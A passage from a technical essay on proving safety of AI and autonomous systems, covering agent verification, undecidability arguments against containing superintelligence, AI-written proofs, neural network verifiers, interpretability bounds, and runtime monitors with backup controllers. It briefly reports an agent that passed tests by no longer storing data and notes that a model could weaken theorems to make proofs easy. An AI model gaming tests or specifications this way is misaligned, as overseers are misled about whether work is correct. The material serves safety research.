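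| What happens | What the agent believes | Does the formula hold? | Does the aircraft turn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sensor detects the other aircraft and the controls work | An aircraft is approaching; it is turning right | Yes | Yes |
| The sensor misses the other aircraft | Nothing is approaching | Yes, because the rule does not apply | No |
| The sensor works but a control surface jams, and no alarm reports it | An aircraft is approaching; it is turning right | Yes | No |

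If the sensor misses one head-on encounter in 1,000 and the controls jam unnoticed in one in 10,000, the aircraft will fail to turn in up to 1.1 encounters per 1,000. The proof removes a third source of failure, in which the agent has the right information and chooses wrongly, but it cannot lower the rate from the other two.

An agent with no sensors could satisfy □B¬bad, since it might never believe that anything was wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore ask for a separate analysis of how accurate the agent's beliefs are. They defend this division by comparing agents with human pilots. Certifiers usually assume that a pilot with good information will try to keep the aircraft safe, but they can check whether an agent will try to do so.

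Attempting a proof can also reveal mistakes. An attempt to prove that a satellite would always return to its planned path failed, because an order that arrived while the satellite was dealing with a broken fuel line could leave it trying to move to two places at once. Writing rules as formulas can also expose conflicts between them. Another of the Rules of the Air forbids right turns near an airfield unless the pilot has been told otherwise. An aircraft that meets another head-on there has to break either this rule or the one that requires it to turn right, unless somebody specifies that avoiding a collision comes first.

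The method has two large limits. First, it treats belief as all or nothing, so it cannot yet compare a small risk with a larger one. As a result, an agent that believed every option was dangerous would have no permitted choice. Second, it requires beliefs and plans that an engineer can read. Luckcuck recommends using symbolic programs of this kind for high-level decisions and confining neural networks to tasks like recognising objects, but many newer agents use neural networks for these decisions too.

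### The impossibility argument

Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable seems to rule out proofs like these. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Undecidable means that no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write a program P that runs H on P itself, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about P in either case.

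Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. To see why, take any program T and any input I, and give a cart these two instructions:

1. Stand still and run T on I.
2. If T stops, drive into the nearest person.

The cart attacks someone exactly when T halts. A tool that could decide, for every possible cart program, whether it would ever attack anyone would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such tool can exist. Changing the second instruction gives the same result for other kinds of behaviour.

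*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this construction to argue that people could not reliably contain a machine far more intelligent than themselves. It defines containment as a control program that blocks an AI when running it would harm humans and allows it otherwise. The control program would have to judge every program correctly, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

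The proof depends heavily on the second half of their definition, which requires the control not to block harmless programs. Without that requirement, containment is easy, since the control could block everything. A more useful control would run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs because a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But C is also a general-purpose language, and seL4's developers proved their particular C program correct. Handling the state of the world is difficult, but because it is hard to model, not because of Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy (2020), who is pessimistic about control, notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

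In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend building AI from parts whose properties have been proved. They assume a judge, a program that classifies an AI's output for a given input as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. But if an AI always finishes its computation, a filter can replace any output judged unacceptable with a harmless default, so the combined system satisfies the judge by construction.

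The guarantee depends on the judge being correct, and Melo and colleagues concede that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. Their definition also requires some acceptable output for every input, but an aircraft about to collide may have none. They add that running a model in a loop, as agents do, breaks the guarantee, because the loop may never end and the judge checks only one output at a time. They propose forcing every agent to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. This is stricter than necessary, because the carts' token rule and seL4 both run indefinitely, and an invariant proves each of them safe at every step.

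Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. By "safe" they mean that the system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". "Trusted" means that people assume it is safe. A generally intelligent system must have some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. Their counterexample, for a system A that judges whether programs stop, is a program that does the following:

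*If A answers that this program always stops, loop forever. Otherwise, stop.*

If A answers that the program stops, the answer is false, so a safe A never gives it. Because A never says the program stops, the program does stop, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in two lines. A has failed at a problem that humans can solve, so by definition it is not generally intelligent.

The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on deployment. "Safe" here concerns false statements, not injuries, and a system that fails a single contrived puzzle doesn't count as generally intelligent. A cart that answered "don't know" to this puzzle would be no worse at its job. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities, but they acknowledge that looser definitions of all three terms may be compatible and still useful.

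These theorems show that no single test works for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the halting theorem still allows an algorithm to answer correctly for some programs. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and developers can rewrite a rejected program until the checker accepts it. HACMS researchers went further and wrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language deliberately restricted so that it cannot express every program.

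Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply to real computers, which have finite memory, so an exhaustive search would eventually end. Melo and colleagues observe that this does not help in practice, because even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. For engineers, the difficulty is finding a proof for a particular program with reasonable effort.

### What AI has done to the price

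In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculated that seL4's original proof took half a person-day per line of code. He forecast that AI would make verification mainstream, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A language model can make thousands of bad attempts at no risk, since the proof assistant rejects them.

Measured gains since then have been large, from about 27% for GPT-4 on theorems from seL4 itself to 52% of 660 theorems for a newer model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the newer model, which is small enough to run locally, in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different selections of theorems, and the newer model was given the relevant definitions and earlier results with each one.

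Larger models have completed whole verification projects. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, proved one stage of a compiler correct from scratch. The researchers gave guidance and reviewed the result but wrote none of the formal proof. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share memory. According to a talk from the Lean project (2026), this took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and a person still had to supply the new proof strategies.

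The verification company Theorem had models translate 1,276 definitions and theorems from a textbook into Lean and prove each translation faithful. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that the models did 97% unaided and that people spent about two days on six of the hardest. It estimates that people working alone would have needed more than two and a half years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) extended this to software in everyday use. Working with Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, three times the length of seL4's. Nobody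 will read them, but nobody needs to if the checker is sound and the theorems state the right properties. Neither condition is guaranteed. Lean itself was found to have a soundness bug in 2026, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests on AI-written proofs before relying on them.

These figures leave little doubt that the price of a proof has fallen steeply, but they cover ordinary software, including the software around an agent. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had Claude formalise the company's toolkit for building agents and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this excellent bug-finding but argue that it does not prove the code correct, because the result depends on the model and specification that Claude wrote.

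### The right specification

Proofs tend to be easiest when the specification already exists. The seL4 theorems had already been written down, a compiler has to preserve the meaning of a program, and Theorem's translations had an original to match. In other cases, somebody has to decide what to prove, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that standard tools offer little help in judging that choice.

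Even a sensible specification can leave out the main purpose of a program. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is essential, but a program that never compressed anything would also have it. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if the specification had required the database to store data.

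Handing both jobs to AI makes such gaps more likely to go unnoticed, since a model that has to produce a proof can weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends that people review specifications carefully and test them, for instance on many random inputs. For lean-zip, a reviewer could add a requirement that certain files get smaller, which could be stated in a proof assistant just as the first requirement was.

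Agents that act in the physical world are harder to verify. The rule "never write past the end of this buffer" has an exact meaning in terms of memory addresses, but "brake when a person is in the aisle" needs a variable that is true when a person is there, and a cart has only camera pixels to set it from. Nobody has written a formula that defines a person in terms of pixels, so engineers train neural networks to recognise people.

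## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A neural network is a long calculation whose fixed numbers, called weights, come from training. Anyone with a copy can read every weight and compute the output for any input. A proof has to cover a range of inputs, which is much harder because the network follows different formulas in different parts of that range.

In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we fix which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. For 300 neurons, that is about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

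### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a network slows a warehouse cart when it strays from the middle of an aisle. The input x is the cart's offset in metres, from −1 to 1, and the output y is the cut in speed in metres per second. The network has two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation does this by passing ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

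1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1. The method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x: the first outputs 1 only when the cart is a metre to one side, and the second only when it is a metre to the other. Splitting the range at zero fixes this:

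| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds. But each further split can double the number of cases, so verification tools are designed to split as little as possible. The best ones bound each neuron's output with straight lines, which reflect how the output depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split.

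### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Early specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300. These were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 networks replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks' inputs vary continuously, so any finite set of tests leaves gaps.

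Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and treats a neuron's on and off states as separate cases only when necessary. Often, after it had done this for about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the other neurons' values determined whether they were on or off.

| Property | Result | Total time |
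| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks; four ran out of time | 110 hours |
| No "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
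| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Ran out of time | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks because the specification was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow aircraft, but the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable.

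Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm can quickly find one or rule one out in every case. The problem is still decidable, because a tool could in principle check every on-off pattern.

These proofs cover only the network's advice. To show that aircraft following the advice will not collide, engineers also need a model of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left combining the proofs with such a model to future work.

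### The 2026 verification competition

ACAS Xu is now one of 30 benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, and each of its queries has a time limit of 116 seconds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. It combines straight-line bounds with case-splitting and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 queries solved. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code.

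The people who propose benchmarks choose networks and queries to suit the competition, so the 94% doesn't measure how many ordinary networks a tool could verify. One benchmark that gives a better idea of the difficulty uses image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, on small photographs in ten categories. The best of them labels 85% of test photographs correctly. A slightly narrower one labels 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of the photographs that the label is correct and stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8, the figures fall to 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so networks trained to make proofs easier are currently much less accurate.

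The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets). The 18 queries about it range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty, because transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when small. The two image transformers in the competition have about 70,000 parameters each, because their designers cut them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them. They label only about 60% of photographs correctly.

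Researchers are specifying more complex properties. A new specification language can express queries about several networks or several runs of the same network, such as whether a larger input ever produces a smaller output. Some benchmarks check whether a network's settings for a power grid stay close enough to the limits on its lines and generators, and others test certificates for networks that control physical systems.

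A positive answer is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner on one occasion, gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most tools also model the network using exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step, so it can give a different answer for an input very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for software.

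### Local robustness and harm to bystanders

Many of the competition's image queries concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not alter the answer. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ,

where ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. Such a proof rules out errors from slight sensor noise, and from attackers who make tiny alterations to an image.

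A proof of robustness does not show that the label is right. If the warehouse cart's network classifies a picture of a kneeling worker as clear floor, the proof for that picture shows that the network will make the same mistake on every nearly identical picture. If the worker moves an arm, many pixels can change by far more than 8 out of 255, and the proof then does not cover the new picture.

"Never endanger a bystander" is a requirement on trajectories. To prove that a system meets it, engineers need a world model and a definition of a bystander in terms of the network's inputs. The inputs to ACAS Xu were already distances, angles and speeds, but a camera supplies only pixels, and no definition of a bystander in terms of pixels exists.

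One workaround is to train another network to generate the pictures. In a competition benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. The verifier then tries to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every scene generated from a small range of those numbers. This gives "a vehicle ten metres ahead" an exact meaning, but the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw, which may not include an overturned lorry.

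Text has a similar problem. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every one in the worst case, so practical verification needs a set of inputs that can be described compactly.

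Another competition benchmark creates such a set for chatbots that must disclose they are not human. Researchers used a language model to convert questions such as "are you a robot?", and paraphrases of them, into points in a 30-dimensional space. They drew a box around each group of paraphrases. The tools had to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as that kind of question. Such a proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box or the language model that produced the points. The chatbot could also recognise the question and still lie.

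### Proofs from a network's internal structure

Researchers might be able to prove a network's behaviour with much less calculation if they knew what algorithm it had learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out such algorithms from the weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

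The network learned a simple algorithm. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets slightly over half the attention, and for most inputs the largest number gets nearly all of it. A proof can use this to avoid checking all 16.8 million inputs separately. One version checks only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, and assumes the worst-case order for them.

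| Proof method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. The explanation leaves out many small, apparently random contributions from the weights. These mostly cancel, but a proof that cannot show this must assume that they combine in the most harmful way. In some of the short proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify these "structureless" errors, which compound from one part of a network to the next, as a key obstacle. The method can also be used to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful explanation should yield a tighter bound from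 a shorter proof.

Researchers have since applied formal bounds to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how attention can change in the first two layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a model and whose active neurons have readable labels. In one example, replacing one word with a synonym in a sentence about growing a pathogen culture changed the labels to ones about workplace culture. A safety reviewer relying on the labels would have stopped the original request and allowed the reworded one.

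Ladner and Althoff then proved upper limits on the difference between the stand-ins and GPT-2's real layers under such changes, and further training of one stand-in cut its limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active labels could be proved to survive a change of synonyms. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2's own lack of robustness, since its next-token prediction changes for 21% of the sentences when a synonym replaces a single word.

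A more drastic approach is to extract the learned algorithm as an ordinary program, verify it, and deploy it in place of the network. The physicist Max Tegmark has based a policy proposal partly on this idea. For the task of finding the largest number, the extracted program is one line long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes converting transformers into state machines with a number on each transition, which are better suited to model checking. Deploying the extracted program removes the need to prove that it matches the network, but the program will lack any ability that the extraction missed, which for a language model could be most of what makes it useful.

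### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American research organisation, aims for good estimates where proofs are infeasible. It uses heuristic arguments to calculate from a network's weights how the network will probably behave. Researchers assume by default that quantities are unrelated, and revise the estimate when somebody finds a reason that they are related.

The two-neuron network above shows how this works. Suppose x now follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each average 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so y averages about 0.80. We can calculate this without running the network. For the variance of y, treating the neurons as independent gives a first estimate of 0.68. Correcting for the fact that one neuron is always off when the other is on gives the true value, 0.36.

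Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of random networks with 256 neurons per layer. Their algorithm calculates averages, covariances and more complex statistics of the same kind for each layer from those of the layer before. With four hidden layers, its best versions were 10 to 100 times more efficient than running the network on random inputs.

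The advantage was especially large for rare events, which matter most for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,700 test runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Actually doing 5,700 test runs would give about a 1% chance of seeing such an event. If the algorithm worked for deployed systems, it could provide evidence about failures too rare to appear in testing.

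So far, the estimation method works only for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The accuracy results are averages over many random networks, so they do not guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular one. Training makes the estimates less reliable because it selects weights that work together in ways a default assumption of independence would miss.

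ARC plans to monitor training and record such structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC considers monitoring necessary because the same could be true of a network's weights. It acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. It also lacks a mathematical definition of good behaviour to estimate, and one of its researchers calls this the most neglected part of its agenda. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

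### Frontier-scale models

None of these methods can yet guarantee useful behaviour from a complete frontier model. Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not scale even to all of GPT-2. They hope to verify each layer separately and join the proofs, but each proof must then cover every output the previous layer can produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the range they could cover was about five times too small. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times larger than GPT-2.

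ARC's director tests understanding of a model by asking whether anyone can predict its success rate on randomly generated maths problems by analysing how it works. Nobody can do this for GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model released in 2026, although anyone can measure the rate by giving it the problems. Faster verifiers may eventually help, but someone would still have to specify, in terms of tokens, what the model must never do.

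Most of the networks that engineers can verify today are small and have either a few physically meaningful inputs, as in ACAS Xu, or a narrow task, such as checking a larger system's inputs. When a system relies on a larger network, its engineers can still try to prove that the rest of the system limits what the network can do.

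## How can an unproved controller be kept within proved physical limits?

Engineers who cannot prove that a controller is safe may still be able to use it with runtime assurance, which checks the controller's actions while it runs and switches to a trusted backup before the system crosses a limit. The proof then has to cover only the checks and the backup, and both can be much simpler than the controller.

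### Monitor and backup

A runtime assurance system repeats four steps:

1. An untrusted controller proposes an action. The controller can be a neural network, newly written software or a human pilot.
2. A monitor calculates where the action could take the system before the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

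The backup must take over while it can still keep the system within its limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the system within the limits indefinitely.

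The proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set. At each check, either the proposed action keeps it there until the next check, or the backup takes over and keeps it there. So the system never leaves the safe set, whatever the controller proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can make the controller more complicated, or replace it, without repeating the proof.

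### From Simplex to shielding

This design comes from the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), researchers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while it runs.

The monitor must determine whether a state is in the safe set. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, which makes each check quick, but for a complicated machine they can usually identify only part of it, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. This works better for complicated machines but takes more computing power, and Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations can be less accurate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026)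 describes the same trade-off in current systems and mentions chattering, in which a safety system rapidly alternates between intervening and returning control. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the system meets a stated condition for release.

Engineers do not always have to prove a backup controller correct beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plans at run time. The monitor allows an action only if it has confirmed a safe escape plan from the state that action leads to. Otherwise, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 fighter jets controlled by neural networks, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

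Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An untrained agent will try dangerous actions because it has not tried them before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields that either remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Both versions need a model of the environment.

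*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding on small grid worlds, including one with a slippery floor and lava on some squares. Before training, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling into the lava. The shield uses this calculation and a chosen threshold to block moves that are too risky. In another grid, an adversary chases the agent. The shield's calculation assumes that the adversary always makes the worst possible move for the agent, so the agent doesn't have to get caught to learn how to escape.

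Like model checking, these calculations are limited by the number of possible states. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, an agent and two adversaries have a trillion possible combinations of positions.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second (m/s). Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. Between checks, the untrusted controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so engineers have to assume that it will:

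1. Before the next check, the vehicle travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m.
2. Its speed rises to 10.2 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 m.

The backup must therefore take over at any check where the obstacle is less than about 11.4 m away. If the obstacle is just beyond that distance, the unproved controller drives for another 0.1 seconds, and in the worst case the vehicle then stops right at the obstacle.

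Now suppose that the ground is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s². In the same worst case, the vehicle hits the obstacle at

√(10.2² − 2 × 3 × 10.40) ≈ 6.5 m/s.

The proof was correct for a vehicle that could brake at 5 m/s². If the engineers had assumed 3 m/s², the backup would have taken over at 18.4 m. On ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², the distance would be 53 m, and a vehicle that always kept that distance would be of little use in a warehouse. The engineers could measure the floor's grip, but the proof would then depend on that measurement. They could also limit the vehicle to about 7.8 m/s in the wet, which would make the original 11.4 m enough.

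### Barrier functions

A barrier function generalises the braking rule. It gives each state x a number h(x), which is negative in every state that breaks a limit. The safe set contains the states where h(x) is zero or more. For the vehicle, with d the distance to the obstacle and v its speed, a suitable choice is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/10.

The system stays safe if it starts with h ≥ 0 and if, whenever h = 0,

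dh/dt ≥ 0.

This means that h is not falling at the edge of the safe set, so, for reasonably smooth systems, it cannot become negative.

A control barrier function goes further and limits how fast the system may approach the edge. In every safe state, some available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. A safety filter allows any action that satisfies this inequality and otherwise substitutes one that does. For the vehicle, the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration, a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). At 10 m/s, with α equal to 1 per second, it works out as follows:

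| Distance to obstacle | h | What the filter allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 20 m | Any acceleration the vehicle can manage |
| 20 m | 10 m | No acceleration |
| 15 m | 5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The filter intervenes gradually, whereas the earlier rule switches all at once. The figures still assume braking at 5 m/s². They also assume continuous checking, so a system that checks every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

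### Certificates for random disturbances

If gusts of wind or slippery patches can push a system in any direction, it may be impossible to prove that it will never reach an unsafe state. A supermartingale certificate can still put a bound on the probability. It is a function V of the state with four properties:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at the start.
3. V never rises in expectation from one step to the next.
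4. V is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 0.001. To see why, let p be that chance, and stop each run if it reaches an unsafe state. The stopped runs alone contribute at least 1,000p to the average value of V. That average starts at 1 or less and never rises, so 1,000p ≤ 1. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000.

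For example, suppose a cart is lining up with its charging dock. At each step it moves 10 cm towards the centre line with probability 2/3 and 10 cm away with probability 1/3, and it stops when it reaches the line. It starts 10 cm off, and a wall stands 110 cm from the line. Let V = 2ᵏ/2, where k is the offset in units of 10 cm. V is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the wall, and its expected value stays the same at every step, since ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × V/2 = V. The chance of hitting the wall is therefore at most one in 1,024, and the exact figure is one in 2,047.

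Unlike a risk per step, this bound does not grow with time, but only because the cart eventually stops. If the cart kept wandering away from the line, it would hit the wall sooner or later, and no such V would exist.

### Certificates that networks learn

Finding h or V by hand is hard for all but simple systems. Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as the certificate and use a separate program to check it. If the check fails, they add the states where it failed to the training examples. As Nora Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, this has the same appeal as AI-written proofs, because people only have to trust the checker.

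In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) presented the first method for learning a certificate that a system will, with at least a chosen probability and no time limit, reach a target without first entering an unsafe area. They tested it on three tasks. A program can check such a certificate by dividing the possible states into small cells, testing one point in each, and allowing a margin for how much the certificate's value could change within the cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and eight give 10¹⁶.

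Their next paper, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), shows how weak the resulting guarantees can be. They trained an agent to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, with random noise at each step. The state had only two variables, the agent's coordinates. The method could not verify the whole journey at once, and the policy trained for it sometimes hit a wall. Splitting the journey into shorter trips worked, with a limit of four hours' computing for each. The guaranteed probabilities of success for individual trips included 57.7% and 75.1%. Three trips in a row at 72% each would have a combined guarantee of only about 37%. Yet none of the plotted runs of the final policy touched a wall, which suggests that the agent was considerably safer than the method could prove.

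The same paper also improves the bound by using the facts that V falls on average and that the system can move only a limited distance in one step. In the nine rooms, V then needs to reach only about 100 in unsafe states, instead of 1,000, to guarantee 99.9%. Other researchers are making the checks faster. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports better performance than existing methods, particularly for systems with many variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the straight-line bounds used by tools such as α,β-CROWN.

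### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

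Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human as the untrusted controller. It gets its position from GPS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, and commands a 5 g pull-up at the last moment. The pilot can override it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system uses no machine learning and acts later than a human pilot would, to avoid disrupting missions.

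Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Individual saves can be convincing when the pilot was unconscious and could not have pulled up. But the total may be out of date, because parts of Lockheed Martin's web page date from about 2019 and the head of its Israeli branch gave the same numbers in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

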